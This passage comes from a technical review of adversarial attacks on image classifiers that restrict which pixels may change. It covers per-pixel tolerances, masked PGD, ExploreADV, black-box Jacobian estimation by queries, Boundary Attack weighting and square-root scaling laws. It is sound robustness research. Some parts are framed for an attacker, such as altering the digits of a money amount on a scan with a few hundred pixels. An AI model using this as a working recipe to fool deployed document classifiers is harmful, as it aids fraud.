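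On a linear margin with a single rival and no pixel at the edge of its range, both versions give the same final image. Under the listing, the scores at the barely changed image keep falling short, so v keeps growing. After 30 rounds, Δx is 2.6 times as long as necessary, and the line search then shortens it to the right length. All the derivatives come from images no more than about a quarter of the way to the boundary, which on a curved margin would lose much of the benefit of recomputing them.

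The second α is probably a mistake in the listing. The listing also computes a pseudoinverse in every round but never uses it, apparently a leftover from Algorithm 1. Beerens and Higham have released their code, which would show which version produced their results. The text is the better guide for reimplementing the attack.

### Algorithm 4: the tolerances as a mask

To avoid moving every permitted pixel to its limit, Algorithm 4 keeps the conditions of Algorithm 3 but replaces the objective with ‖D(v + δv)‖₂, the 2-norm of the whole perturbation. The ceiling u is still an unknown, but because it no longer appears in the objective, it can be as large as necessary and doesn't limit the perturbation.

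Because of this change, Algorithm 4 uses f only as a mask, a consequence the paper does not stress. This was already true of the closed formula for one margin, and it holds for the full algorithm with any number of labels and rounds. Suppose one attacker uses f = x, another uses a mask on the ink, and both have the same perturbation Δx after some round. In the next round, each can choose any δx that is zero off the support, because a suitable δv exists whenever the tolerance is positive. Both minimise ‖Δx + δx‖₂, and the conditions on scores and pixel range involve only δx. Such a problem has exactly one best δx, so both attackers choose it. Since both start from Δx = 0, they agree after every round and in the line search.

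The sizes of the tolerances do matter in Algorithm 3. For example, an image might have a dark pixel at 0.80 and a faint pixel at 0.05, with a linear margin of 0.3 and a gradient of (0.5, −0.4). The attacker then wants to lighten the dark pixel and darken the faint one.

| Attack | Dark pixel after the attack | Faint pixel after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 3, mask | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Algorithm 3, f = x | 0.23 | 0.09 |
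| Algorithm 4, mask or f = x | 0.43 | 0.34 |

With f = x, Algorithm 3 changes each pixel by 71% of its value. Algorithm 4 makes the faint pixel nearly seven times as dark, regardless of which tolerance vector the attacker supplies.

To keep the relative changes small as well, an attacker could run Algorithm 4 with f = x and fix u at, say, 0.2 instead of leaving it free. Each round's plan would then change no permitted pixel by more than 20% of its value, but the problem might have no solution, and the line search would need the same cap. The attacker could also minimise the 2-norm of v instead of Dv. For a single linear margin, the change in each pixel is then proportional to f_i²w_i, so faint pixels hardly change. If the attacker uses Algorithm 4 unmodified, the mask is a better choice for f than x. With f = x, a pixel one grey level above blank has a tolerance of 1/255, so its entry of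 v must be 255 times the change it represents. Such differences in scale can slow an iterative solver, though they don't affect the exact answer.

### Derivatives from queries alone

A black-box attacker can estimate the Jacobian with finite differences, raising one pixel at a time by a small step h and dividing the change in the scores by h:

(F(x + he_i) − F(x)) / h,

where e_i is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The result is the column of A that belongs to pixel i. A full Jacobian takes one query per pixel plus one for the unchanged image.

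Beerens and Higham found estimated derivatives as good as exact ones when they tested Algorithms 2 and 4 with h = 0.001. They used two networks, their main one and a convolutional network, which detects small local patterns across the image and has 99% accuracy. The second network is a useful check because its scores have kinks, where the slope changes abruptly, and the estimate is unreliable when a step crosses one.

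At 785 queries per Jacobian, 30 rounds take 23,550 queries for one image and one target label, not counting the line search. Beerens and Higham's formula requires probing every pixel, but Algorithms 3 and 4 use A only in the product AD, in which the columns of fixed pixels are zero. The attacker therefore needs to probe only the pixels in the support. For a digit with 150 inked pixels, this takes 151 queries per Jacobian and 4,530 for 30 rounds, less than a fifth of the full number.

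The attack was easier in this experiment than it would be against many real systems. The networks accepted any number as a pixel value, but an ordinary greyscale file stores only 256 levels. A step of 0.001 is about a quarter of one level and would disappear when the file was saved, so the attacker would have to use steps of at least 1/255, or about 0.0039. Pixels at full ink need a step downwards, because a step upwards would leave the permitted range. A system that rounds its scores may also hide the tiny differences that the estimate depends on. If a system reports precise probabilities instead of scores, the attacker can still make the estimate, because the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between the two scores.

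### Where the linear approximation fails

A linear approximation is accurate near the image where the attacker computed it and less accurate farther away. Restricted attacks generally need larger changes than unrestricted ones, so this loss of accuracy affects them more. Beerens and Higham suggest this may be why a sensitivity measure based on derivatives predicted the size of their componentwise attacks less well than the size of their normwise attacks.

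Recomputing the derivatives helps with curvature but doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation, since each round uses only information from near the current image. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, tried to improve on linear rounds by including second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change. When used from the start, this method sometimes found no attack, or only a large one. They therefore begin with linear rounds, which solve nearly the same problem as Algorithm 2, and use second derivatives only to refine the result.

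They compared the combined method with four established attacks on 500 MNIST test images. On an ordinarily trained network, the median 2-norm of its perturbations was 1.22, against 1.24 to 1.31 for the others. On two networks trained to resist attacks, the best of the other attacks had smaller medians, 2.48 against 2.53 on one and 1.44 against 1.55 on the other. Second derivatives therefore bring at most a modest gain over other good methods. None of these attacks restricted which pixels could change.

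The step fraction α matters more on some networks than on others. In short runs by Beuzeville and colleagues with linear rounds only, values from 0.8 to 1.1 gave median sizes between 1.76 and 1.83 on the ordinary network. On one of the resistant networks, the median rose from 1.68 at α = 0.4 to 2.01 at α = 0.5. Beerens and Higham made a more cautious choice of 0.1. A larger α could save a black-box attacker many queries, because on a linear margin two rounds at 0.9 cover 99% of the distance. However, values that suit an unrestricted attack may not suit a restricted one.

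Beuzeville and colleagues also found that their method converged better when it started from a random image of the target label instead of the image under attack. An attacker with a tolerance vector can't do this directly, because another handwritten digit has ink where the original has blank paper and so already breaks the constraint. The attacker would have to take the difference between the two images and set it to zero wherever the tolerance is zero, which leaves a mixture that may not resemble the target.

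Linearisation fails when the system turns a scan into pure black and white before classifying it, as the signature procedure described earlier does. A small change to a grey pixel then has no effect unless it moves the pixel across the threshold. Nearly all the derivatives with respect to the scan are zero, and so are nearly all finite differences with a step of 0.001. The linearised problem therefore has no solution, even though changing the right pixels from black to white might still change the label. An attacker would have to search directly for pixels to flip, or use the derivatives of the classifier that follows the thresholding step to guess which ones to flip.

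### Cost on larger images

The amount of computation per round depends on how the attacker obtains the derivatives. With white-box access, one backward pass through the network gives the derivatives of one score with respect to all pixels, so a ten-label classifier needs one forward and ten backward passes per round, whatever the size of the mask. With finite differences, each query gives the change in all the scores for one pixel, so the amount of computation grows with the number of permitted pixels and hardly depends on the number of labels.

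The main difficulty for a white-box attacker is therefore a large number of outputs. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives the extreme example of a network that reproduces a 680 by 480 pixel colour image and so has as many outputs as inputs. Its Jacobian contains around 800 billion numbers, too many to store in most settings. A ten-label classifier for the same images would have a Jacobian of about 10 million numbers, which an ordinary computer handles easily. Second derivatives take much more computation. Beuzeville and colleagues estimate that a full set requires one forward and one backward pass per pixel, though under a mask the attacker would need them only for the pixels in the support.

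Text recognition lies between these cases. The model TrOCR transcribes a line of handwriting as a sequence of word pieces, each chosen from a large vocabulary. Beerens and Higham (2023) attacked it in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* by adapting the 2-norm algorithm to compare the target piece only with the model's current output. This takes two gradients for each piece the attacker wants to change, instead of one for every entry in the vocabulary. A third piece may end up with the highest score, as in the example with three labels, but it then becomes the current output, and the next round lowers its score. This version has no tolerance vector and may change any pixel. Beerens and Higham also dropped the pixel-range condition to make the comparison with other attacks fairer.

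The number of queries a black-box attacker needs depends heavily on how many pixels may change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for photograph classifiers, has 150,528 values, so 30 Jacobians take about 4.5 million queries. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million pixels. If ink covers 5% of it, probing all the ink once takes about 435,000 queries. The attacker can greatly reduce this by changing only the strokes of one digit in a sum of money, perhaps a few hundred pixels. But with fewer pixels to change, the attacker has fewer ways to lower the margin, so those pixels may have to change more.

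## Per-pixel limits in gradient attacks and how the limits are set

Algorithms 3 and 4 search for the smallest change that a tolerance vector allows. An attacker can also choose ε in advance and run projected gradient descent (PGD), which needs no optimisation solver. Two small modifications make PGD satisfy |Δx_i| ≤ ε f_i.

### Projected gradient descent with a limit for each pixel

In each round, the attacker computes the derivatives of the loss J at the current image and updates every pixel in three steps:

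1. Move pixel i in the direction that raises the loss, by a distance proportional to its tolerance: z_i = x_old,i + α f_i · sign(∂J/∂x_i).
2. Clip z_i to the interval from x_i − ε f_i to x_i + ε f_i, where x_i is the original value.
3. Clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.

The two clips give the same result in either order because x_i lies in both intervals. The attacker can also clip once, to the range from max(x_i − ε f_i, 0) to min(x_i + ε f_i, 1), as Croce and Hein do with their own tolerances in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*.

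The scaled step comes from the change of variables Δx_i = f_i v_i. The derivative of the loss with respect to v_i is f_i ∂J/∂x_i, which has the same sign as ∂J/∂x_i wherever f_i is positive. A sign step of length α in v therefore moves pixel i by α f_i.

Suppose f = x, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.02. A dark pixel at 0.8 may change by up to 0.08, and a faint pixel at 0.1 by up to 0.01. If both took steps of 0.02, the dark pixel would reach its limit in four rounds. The faint pixel would reach its limit in the first round and then jump from one end of its interval to the other whenever its derivative changed sign. With steps scaled by f, the pixels move by 0.016 and 0.002 per round, and both reach their limits after five rounds.

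An attacker may also want to cap the total change. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, study attacks that limit both the change to each value and the average absolute change. After each step, they clip the perturbation to the per-value limits, clip the image to its valid range, and then shrink the perturbation until its average absolute change is within the limit. Shrinking only moves entries towards zero, so it can't break the earlier limits. This sequence doesn't always give the nearest permitted perturbation, but using an exact projection instead changed their success rates only marginally.

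Some software supports such limits. The PGD attack in SecML, a Python library for testing the security of machine learning, accepts separate lower and upper bounds for each input value, so an attacker can set each pixel's interval. The PGD function in Captum, a library for analysing PyTorch models, has an optional mask. Each run tests one ε, so finding the smallest ε that works takes several runs.

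### Masking during the search or after it

An attacker might instead run an ordinary attack on the whole image and then restore the original background. The result obeys the constraint but usually no longer changes the label. The earlier four-pixel example had x = (0.8, 0.5, 0, 0), a margin of 0.3 and a gradient of (0.5, −0.4, −1.0, −0.6). Its smallest unrestricted change in the infinity-norm was (−0.12, +0.12, +0.12, +0.12). Restoring the two blank pixels leaves (−0.12, +0.12, 0, 0), which lowers the margin by only 0.12 × 0.9 = 0.108. A margin of 0.192 remains, so the label stays the same.

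When the margin is linear, the fraction of the attack that remains depends on how much of the gradient lies on the support (the inked pixels). For the infinity-norm, this fraction is the sum of |w_i| over the inked pixels divided by the sum over all pixels, here 0.9 / 2.5 = 36%. For the 2-norm, it is the same ratio with w_i² in place of |w_i|, here 0.41 / 1.77 = 23%. If a digit had 150 inked pixels out of 784 and derivatives of equal size everywhere, 19% would remain under either norm.

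The attacker could then multiply the masked change by 2.5 / 0.9, which gives (−0.333, +0.333, 0, 0). An attack masked from the start would produce the same perturbation, but only because there is one rival and the margin is linear.

With a second rival, scaling up the masked attack can change pixels more than necessary. Suppose the margin against the second rival is 0.27, with gradient (−1.0, 0.8, 0, 0). The first rival is closer if every pixel may change (ε = 0.12 against 0.15), but the second is closer if the blank pixels are fixed (0.15 against 0.333). Reaching the second rival means darkening the dark pixel and lightening the grey one, the opposite of what the masked attack does. An attacker who scales up the masked attack therefore makes more than twice the necessary change. On a real network, the margins also curve, and the unrestricted attack takes its derivatives at images with a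 smudged background, which the attacker will never submit.

Attacks usually apply the mask at every iteration. *Phantom* (2026), a method that alters photographs of faces to hinder face-swapping software, multiplies the gradient by a mask of the face region each time. If the mask contains only zeros and ones, the attacker can multiply either the gradient or the accumulated perturbation by it and get the same result.

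The two differ when the weights are fractional. *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that multiplies the accumulated perturbation by fractional weights in every round. A pixel with a weight of 0.5 would keep only 0.1% of its first step after ten rounds. The paper's weights add up to 1 over the region, so most are far smaller than 0.5, and nearly all of the final perturbation comes from the latest gradient. If f is meant to be a limit, it should scale the step and the clipping interval, as in the three steps above.

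### ExploreADV

*ExploreADV* (Luo, 2022) describes a complete attack system built around per-pixel limits. Its "mask-constraint" is a list of numbers ε_i between 0 and 1, where ε_i is the most that pixel i may change. This is the componentwise constraint with ε f_i written as the single number ε_i. The user can mark a region by dragging a rectangle or brushing over the image, or let the program calculate the limits.

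Luo minimises the infinity-norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any pixel, within fixed limits, whereas Beerens and Higham minimise a single factor that scales all the limits. In the four-pixel example, suppose each inked pixel may change by at most 60% of its value, which is 0.48 for the dark pixel and 0.30 for the grey one. The largest change can then be reduced to 0.36, with the dark pixel losing 0.36 and the grey pixel gaining 0.30, its limit. Minimising the common scale factor with f = x gave changes of −0.40 and +0.25.

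The attack has two stages. The first is an infinity-norm version of DeepFool, which moves every pixel by the same amount towards the nearest boundary and clips each pixel to its limit after every round. If this produces a wrong label within 50 rounds, the second stage looks for a smaller change, using a method by Brendel, Bethge and colleagues that follows the boundary between the two labels. At each step, the method solves a small optimisation problem to find the move that brings the image closest to the original while staying on a linear approximation of the boundary. Luo adds the per-pixel limits to that problem.

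In Luo's printed algorithm, the DeepFool stage calculates the nearest rival and the step length from the gradient over all pixels, including the fixed ones. Each round therefore covers only part of the remaining distance, 36% in the four-pixel example. If the permitted pixels held 5% of the total gradient, 50 rounds on a linear margin would cover 92% of the distance, and the attack would fail even if a permitted change could have succeeded. Luo acknowledges that more rounds might succeed where the system reports a failure. Calculating the step from the permitted pixels alone would avoid the problem.

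It would also correct the choice of rival. In the example with two rivals, the printed algorithm moves toward the first, whose boundary is at a change of 0.333. The second stage then follows that boundary and never finds the smaller change of 0.15 in the opposite direction.

Luo first compared the combined attack, ExploreADV, with four others, setting no per-pixel limits for any of them. The test used 100 correctly classified images for each of seven networks. Two of the networks classify MNIST digits, four classify CIFAR10 images, and one classifies STL10 photographs, which are 96 by 96 pixels. ExploreADV had the smallest average infinity-norm on six of the seven, between 5% and 38% below DeepFool alone. Its lead over the best of the others was small. On a CIFAR10 network trained to resist attacks, for example, it averaged 0.0337 and the next best averaged 0.0343. On that network it took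 7.6 seconds per image, compared with 2.0 for DeepFool and 19.2 for the Brendel and Bethge attack alone. The Brendel and Bethge attack's default search for a starting image can take a million evaluations of the network, while DeepFool needs at most 50 rounds.

### Limits from local variation

Where f = |x| ties each pixel's limit to its brightness, Croce and Hein use the variation around the pixel, because people notice changes in areas of even colour more easily. For a greyscale image their tolerance is

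f_i = σ_i = √min(σ_i^(x), σ_i^(y)).

Here σ_i^(x) is the standard deviation of the values of pixel i and its left and right neighbours, and σ_i^(y) is the standard deviation of the values of pixel i and the neighbours above and below it. The common scale κ has the same role as ε.

On a flat background, all three values are equal in both directions, so both standard deviations are zero and the pixel cannot change. This holds whatever value the background has, so inverting the image makes no difference. Pixels inside a solid stroke are fixed for the same reason, whereas f = |x| gives them the largest tolerance.

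Taking the smaller of the two standard deviations protects horizontal and vertical edges. Beside a vertical edge, the values differ from left to right but not from top to bottom, so the smaller standard deviation is zero. At a diagonal edge, they differ in both directions. The three values in each direction are 0, 0 and 1 or 0, 1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.47, so σ_i is √0.47 = 0.69. The table gives the tolerances for perfectly sharp strokes with ink at 1 and paper at 0.

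| Pixel | f = x | Local variation |
|---|---|---|
| Paper away from the ink | 0 | 0 |
| Paper beside a vertical edge | 0 | 0 |
| Paper beside a diagonal edge | 0 | 0.69 |
| Ink at a diagonal edge | 1 | 0.69 |
| Ink at a vertical edge | 1 | 0 |
| Ink inside a solid stroke | 1 | 0 |

Limits based on local variation don't keep the whole background blank. With κ = 0.8, which Croce and Hein use for MNIST, a blank pixel beside a diagonal edge can rise from 0 to 0.55. An attacker who wants to change only ink can set the limits to zero wherever the original image is zero.

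The square root enlarges small standard deviations. Faint paper grain might produce a standard deviation of 0.01, which becomes a tolerance of 0.1. With κ = 0.8, a pixel with that tolerance may change by 0.08, about 20 of the 255 grey levels. The rule could therefore permit changes to most of the paper in a photographed page.

For colour images Croce and Hein multiply by brightness as well:

y_ij = (1 + λ_i σ_ij) x_ij, with −κ ≤ λ_i ≤ κ,

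where y is the altered image, i is the pixel and j is the colour channel. The tolerance of each colour value is σ_ij x_ij. All three channels share one λ_i, which keeps the hue roughly constant and is stricter than a separate limit on each value. In a colour scan of pure black ink on pure white paper, this rule has the opposite effect to f = x on an MNIST digit: the ink can't change because its values are zero, while some of the paper along the edges can darken.

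Croce and Hein also cap the number of altered pixels at k. Their version of PGD first clips each pixel to its own interval, which is based on local variation. It then keeps the k changes that bring the image closest to where PGD's step would have put it without these limits, and restores the other pixels. With k = 50 and κ = 0.8, an ordinarily trained MNIST network still labelled 49.2% of 500 digits correctly under this attack. When the attack could change only 15 pixels but set them to any value, accuracy fell to 3.6%.

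Luo uses the same local standard deviations but leaves out the square root, so the limit at a sharp diagonal edge is 0.47. The attack fails on many images when the limits are fixed, so an adaptive version multiplies them all by 1.2 after every ten rounds of DeepFool. This can happen four times in 50 rounds, which roughly doubles the limits. A limit of zero stays at zero, so the attack still cannot change flat areas. The table shows success rates on 100 images per network.

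| Network | No per-pixel limits | Fixed limits | Loosened limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 100% | 24% | 60% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 100% | 14% | 52% |
| CIFAR10, trained to resist attacks with DiffAI | 100% | 89% | 99% |
| CIFAR10, trained to resist attacks with PGD | 100% | 58% | 93% |
| STL10, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The low rates on digits fit the formula, since a digit is mostly flat paper and solid ink. Successful attacks under the fixed limits changed about 140 of the 784 pixels on average, compared with 592 and 518 without limits. Loosening the limits also makes them worse at hiding the changes, which they were meant to do. The largest change in a digit then averaged 0.34 on one network and 0.41 on the other.

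### Limits from an outline of the object

Neither brightness nor local variation identifies the object in a photograph. An attacker can get the object's outline from a segmentation model, which assigns a label to every pixel, or from the system under attack if it produces outlines. *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) describes an attack on models that infer an image task from examples. The attack separates foreground from background in the model's output, widens the foreground slightly and confines the perturbation to the widened region, so the attacker doesn't have to draw a mask by hand.

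Widening the outline allows for small errors in it, but also lets the attack change a rim of background. For a pen stroke three pixels wide, adding one pixel on each side would make the region two-thirds larger, and all of the added area would be paper. An attacker who wants to leave the paper unchanged should narrow the outline instead.

Other recent attacks choose pixels during the search. In *SegPAR* (Song et al., 2026), a program trained by reinforcement learning proposes a few pixels to change in a segmentation model's input. The attack takes a mask for each class from the model's first prediction and rewards the program for new errors inside that mask. These masks determine where errors count but don't limit where the input may change. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) starts with the pixels that a segmentation model labels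 least confidently, often near the edges of objects, and gradually extends the attack to more stable ones. Because the set of pixels it changes grows during the attack, the background isn't guaranteed to stay unchanged.

An attacker can also combine several rules. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) gives pixels in selected regions a larger budget than the rest. It also learns a map of weights during the attack, multiplies the perturbation by it, and then clips the result, so the weights can't push a pixel's update past its budget.

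### Importance to the classifier

An importance map estimates how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's answer. It helps an attacker who can choose where to change the image, such as where to put a sticker on a truck. Luo calculates the map with integrated gradients, which multiply each pixel's difference from a baseline image by the average derivative along the straight path between the two images. With an all-black baseline, a blank MNIST pixel has a difference of zero and thus no importance, much as it has no tolerance under f = x. Luo also averages the map over noisy copies of the image, which makes the importance of blank pixels small but not zero.

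Luo rates a region by adding up the importance of its pixels, each weighted by 0.5 + min(x_i, 1 − x_i). The weight is 1 for a mid-grey pixel but only 0.5 for a pure black or white one, because it can change in only one direction.

Luo tested this rating by running the attack on every possible 10 by 10 window of each image, 361 windows for an MNIST digit, to find the one that needed the smallest change. The window with the highest rating needed 1.2 to 1.3 times that change on MNIST, 1.2 to 2.3 times on CIFAR10, and 3.0 times on STL10, with only ten images. The weights for black and white pixels improved the choice on five of the seven networks but made it worse on STL10, where the ratio without them was 2.4. On the largest CIFAR10 network, rating the windows took 34 seconds per image, while running the attack on all of them took more than 5,000.

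Grad-CAM also maps importance, using the activations and derivatives of a network's last convolutional layer. Luo found it less reliable for choosing windows, with ratios of 2.2 on MNIST and 2.7 to 3.2 on CIFAR10. Luo counts a window where no attack succeeds as needing a change of 1, which inflates the ratios for poorly chosen windows.

Qian and colleagues derive their fractional weights from Grad-CAM. They checked the chosen regions by blanking parts of 10,000 CIFAR10 images. Blanking everything outside the region lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, while blanking the region itself lowered it by at least 60. But the regions were large, and the attack changed 2,333 of the 3,072 values in an average image. In *VeilLens* (2026), a study of privacy protection, PGD with a Grad-CAM mask still changed 61.3% of the pixels in street photographs, compared with 99.3% for an unmasked attack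 with the same infinity-norm limit. An importance map is thus a poor substitute for an outline of the object if the background must stay unchanged.

Qian and colleagues also report that their masked attack had more successes and a smaller average 2-norm (0.40 against 0.49) than an established attack by Carlini and Wagner that may change any pixel. A mask can't make the smallest possible perturbation smaller, because the unrestricted attacker may use any perturbation the masked attacker can. So the unrestricted attack, as they ran it, had not found the smallest change. The mask may have made the search easier.

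Shirian and Vadaei separate these two effects by using importance to favor some pixels without forbidding changes to any. All the attacks they compare have the same per-pixel limits and total budget. Their attack adds a reward to the loss for changing pixels of above-average importance and a penalty for changing the others. On ten networks trained to resist attacks, this raised the success rate by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best of three comparable attacks. The next table shows the results of altering the importance map.

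| Importance map | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Shuffled at random | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Inverted | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Correct | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

A shuffled map, which contains no information about where the important pixels are, produced between 31% and 43% of the gain. Concentrating a limited budget on some pixels therefore helps the search even if those pixels are chosen arbitrarily. The guided attack also distorted the images more visibly, and an existing attack designed for this kind of total budget was still stronger.

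Black-box attackers can estimate importance too. *SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, presented at ESANN in April 2026) divides an image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It repeatedly hides random patches and records the classifier's scores. A patch counts as important if the current label's score tends to be high when the patch is visible. The untargeted attack then alters a few patches at a time until the label changes, giving each patch a uniform change and more important patches a larger share of the budget.

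Treating each patch as a unit leaves far fewer quantities to search over than treating each pixel separately. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, SPARC's untargeted attack succeeded 99.6% of the time with an average of 72 queries, including those for the importance map. The attack with the next-lowest average in the comparison used 383. SPARC's targeted version used 1,614 queries but succeeded only 65.7% of the time, while the best competitor reached 99.2% with 9,429. Because SPARC ranks patches by importance alone, it may alter the background. An attacker could prevent this by excluding every patch outside the support.

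### Regional weights in the Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack works even against a system that returns only a label. It starts from an image that has the target label and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping only steps that preserve the target label. Each step combines a random sideways move, which keeps the distance to the original about the same, with a short move towards the original.

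Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, direct the sideways moves with what they call a regional mask:

M = |X_adv − X_orig|,

where X_adv is the current image and X_orig is the original. The entries of M are graded weights, not just zeros and ones. The attack multiplies the random move by M and then restores the move's original length. If two pixels differ from the original by 0.4 and 0.1 and the random move would have changed them equally, the first now changes four times as much as the second. This saves queries, because any new difference in a region that already matches the original would have to be removed later. The attack recalculates M at every step, so the weights follow the remaining differences.

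Brunner and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with up to 15,000 queries each. They counted an attack as successful when the 2-norm of the change fell below 25.89, which corresponds to changing every colour value by 0.05. Some versions replaced the independent noise in each pixel with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern, or used derivatives from a substitute model.

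| Version of the attack | Without regional weights | With regional weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original random noise | 33% | 44% |
| Smooth noise | 57% | 80% |
| Smooth noise and a substitute model | 60% | 85% |

With smooth noise, the weights also cut the median number of queries from 10,826 to 5,485.

Where the two images have exactly the same value at a pixel, the weight is zero and the random move does not change that pixel. Two different photographs seldom have identical values at a pixel, so almost every pixel can change. Two MNIST digits share many blank pixels, and with regional weights alone these would stay blank throughout the attack. Pixels with ink only in the starting digit would still change and could leave grey traces in the background.

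An attacker could turn the same rule into a strict constraint by starting from an image that differs from the original only in the permitted pixels. The weights would then be zero everywhere else, so the background would stay fixed without access to scores or derivatives. But the attacker would first have to find such an image with the target label, and there may be none if few pixels are permitted.

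## How much larger the change must be

A mask can never reduce the size of the smallest successful perturbation, in any norm, because it only limits which pixels the attacker can change. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) states this principle for attacks confined to a subspace, such as changes to a given set of pixels. If a confined attacker can push an image across a decision boundary with a budget ε, an unconfined attacker can do so with the same ε.

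The smallest change that works when the background is off limits can't be smaller than the smallest that works when the whole image can change, but attack algorithms only approximate these minima. If the search over the whole image ends far from the minimum, the restricted attack can find a smaller change, as it did for Qian and colleagues.

### Restricted attacks that come out smaller

Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020), in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*, attacked ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Their attack runs for up to 250 rounds, with no limit on any norm. Each round moves every permitted colour value by 0.004, about one of the 255 levels, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. A mask confines the attack to a central square, an outer frame or a random selection of pixels, covering about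 17%, 28% or 45% of the image. For each pair of networks, they collected 2,000 adversarial images made without a mask on one network that also fooled the other. They then repeated the attack on the same photographs with each mask.

On average, 76% of the masked versions still fooled the second network. Among these, the versions with the smallest central square had an average 2-norm 6% to 48% lower than the unrestricted attack for all six pairs of networks, but the average infinity-norm rose for every pair. For attacks made on ResNet-50 and tested on AlexNet, the average 2-norm fell from 6.79 to 3.54 and the average infinity-norm rose from 0.07 to 0.09.

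Many of the unrestricted attacks cannot have found the smallest perturbation that would work. When Ozbulak and colleagues compared the attacks image by image, 43% of the masked perturbations had a smaller infinity-norm than the unrestricted perturbation of the same photograph. The unrestricted attack could have used the masked perturbation in each of those cases. The average 2-norm was also higher for the largest central square than for the smallest in all six pairs, although the largest square contains the smallest, so its minimum norm cannot be higher.

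This happens partly because the attack changes pixels in equal steps. Suppose an image has four pixels, a margin of 1 and a gradient of (4, 1, 1, 1). An attack that changes all four pixels equally reaches the boundary when each has changed by 1/7, or 0.143, which gives a 2-norm of 0.286. If a mask allows only the first pixel to change, that pixel must change by 0.25, so the mask lowers the 2-norm and raises the largest change, as in the experiment. But the smallest unrestricted change that reaches the boundary has a 2-norm of 1/√19, or 0.229, lower than either. It changes the first pixel four times as much as each of the others, which an attack with equal steps never does.

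The step length also sets a minimum size for the change. One round has a 2-norm of 1.55 over all 150,528 colour values and about 0.62 in the smallest square, so an unrestricted attack can overshoot by more. The averages also leave out the masked attacks that no longer fooled the second network. These were presumably the harder cases, so omitting them would make the masked attacks look smaller.

Confining this particular attack to the centre of a photograph usually lowers its 2-norm, so the practical finding is narrower than the paper's title. Ozbulak and colleagues worry that such attacks could undermine defences that guarantee correct answers within a norm budget, but a valid guarantee already covers every perturbation within the budget, masked or not. Defences tested only against unrestricted attacks have no such guarantee.

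A recent experiment with a different restriction produced a similar reversal. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, fixed the total absolute change to an image and then lowered the cap on the change to any single value. Any change allowed under a lower cap is also allowed under a higher one, so lowering the cap cannot make the best possible attack more successful. Yet the measured success rate rose in two of the 18 main comparisons. One attack on a vision transformer succeeded on 63.5% of ImageNet photographs without a cap and on 67.3% with a cap of 4/255. Shirian and colleagues attribute such rises to the attack's search, which takes a different path when the constraint changes.

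### The square-root law for the 2-norm

If the margin is linear, the smallest change that brings it to zero has a 2-norm of a/‖w_S‖₂, where a is the original margin and w_S is the part of the gradient on the permitted pixels. The change must therefore be larger when less of the gradient lies on those pixels. If m of the d dimensions are chosen at random, they contain on average m/d of the gradient's squared length, so the 2-norm must grow by a factor of about √(d/m).

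*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves how much larger a perturbation must be when only some dimensions can change. The proof covers linear classifiers and extends to those with curved decision boundaries. With 1% of the dimensions available, the perturbation must be about ten times as large as the unrestricted minimum. That minimum is often tiny, so the larger perturbation can still be hard to see in a photograph.

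For a curved boundary, the proof requires the boundary to be nearly flat on the scale of the attack. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by finding the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point, then taking the smallest such ball over all points and both sides. The radius of that ball must be at least about 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary when the attack is confined to 1% of the dimensions, and at least about 26 times that distance at 19%. Under this condition, the factor is roughly between 0.9 and 1.45 times √(d/m), with somewhat wider bounds when m is small.

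They then compared the law with measured attacks on four networks, using 1,000 images per network and a new random subspace for each image. The next table gives the average ratio of measured to predicted size.

| Network | 1/4 of the dimensions | 1/16 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F (ImageNet) | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
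| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The average ratios are very close to the prediction, but the ratio varies more between images as the subspace shrinks. On MNIST, its standard deviation rose from 0.06 with a quarter of the dimensions to 0.34 with a hundredth, or about eight dimensions.

These subspaces consist of random directions, each of which changes nearly every pixel. A random set of pixels keeps the same share of the squared gradient on average, but the share varies more between sets if a few pixels hold most of the gradient.

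By this law, the 2-norm should grow by a factor of 2.4 under the random masks that Ozbulak and colleagues used, with 17% of the pixels open. Their average 2-norms changed by factors between 0.68 and 1.22. Their attacks also had to fool a second network, which the law does not cover. Still, this gap fits the other signs that the unrestricted attacks were larger than necessary.

### Other norms and the success of PGD

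Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, approached the question from the other side. They fixed a budget ε, ran PGD on randomly chosen pixel values and measured how often it succeeded. For a budget on the p-norm, they found that success depends almost entirely on one number,

ε (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

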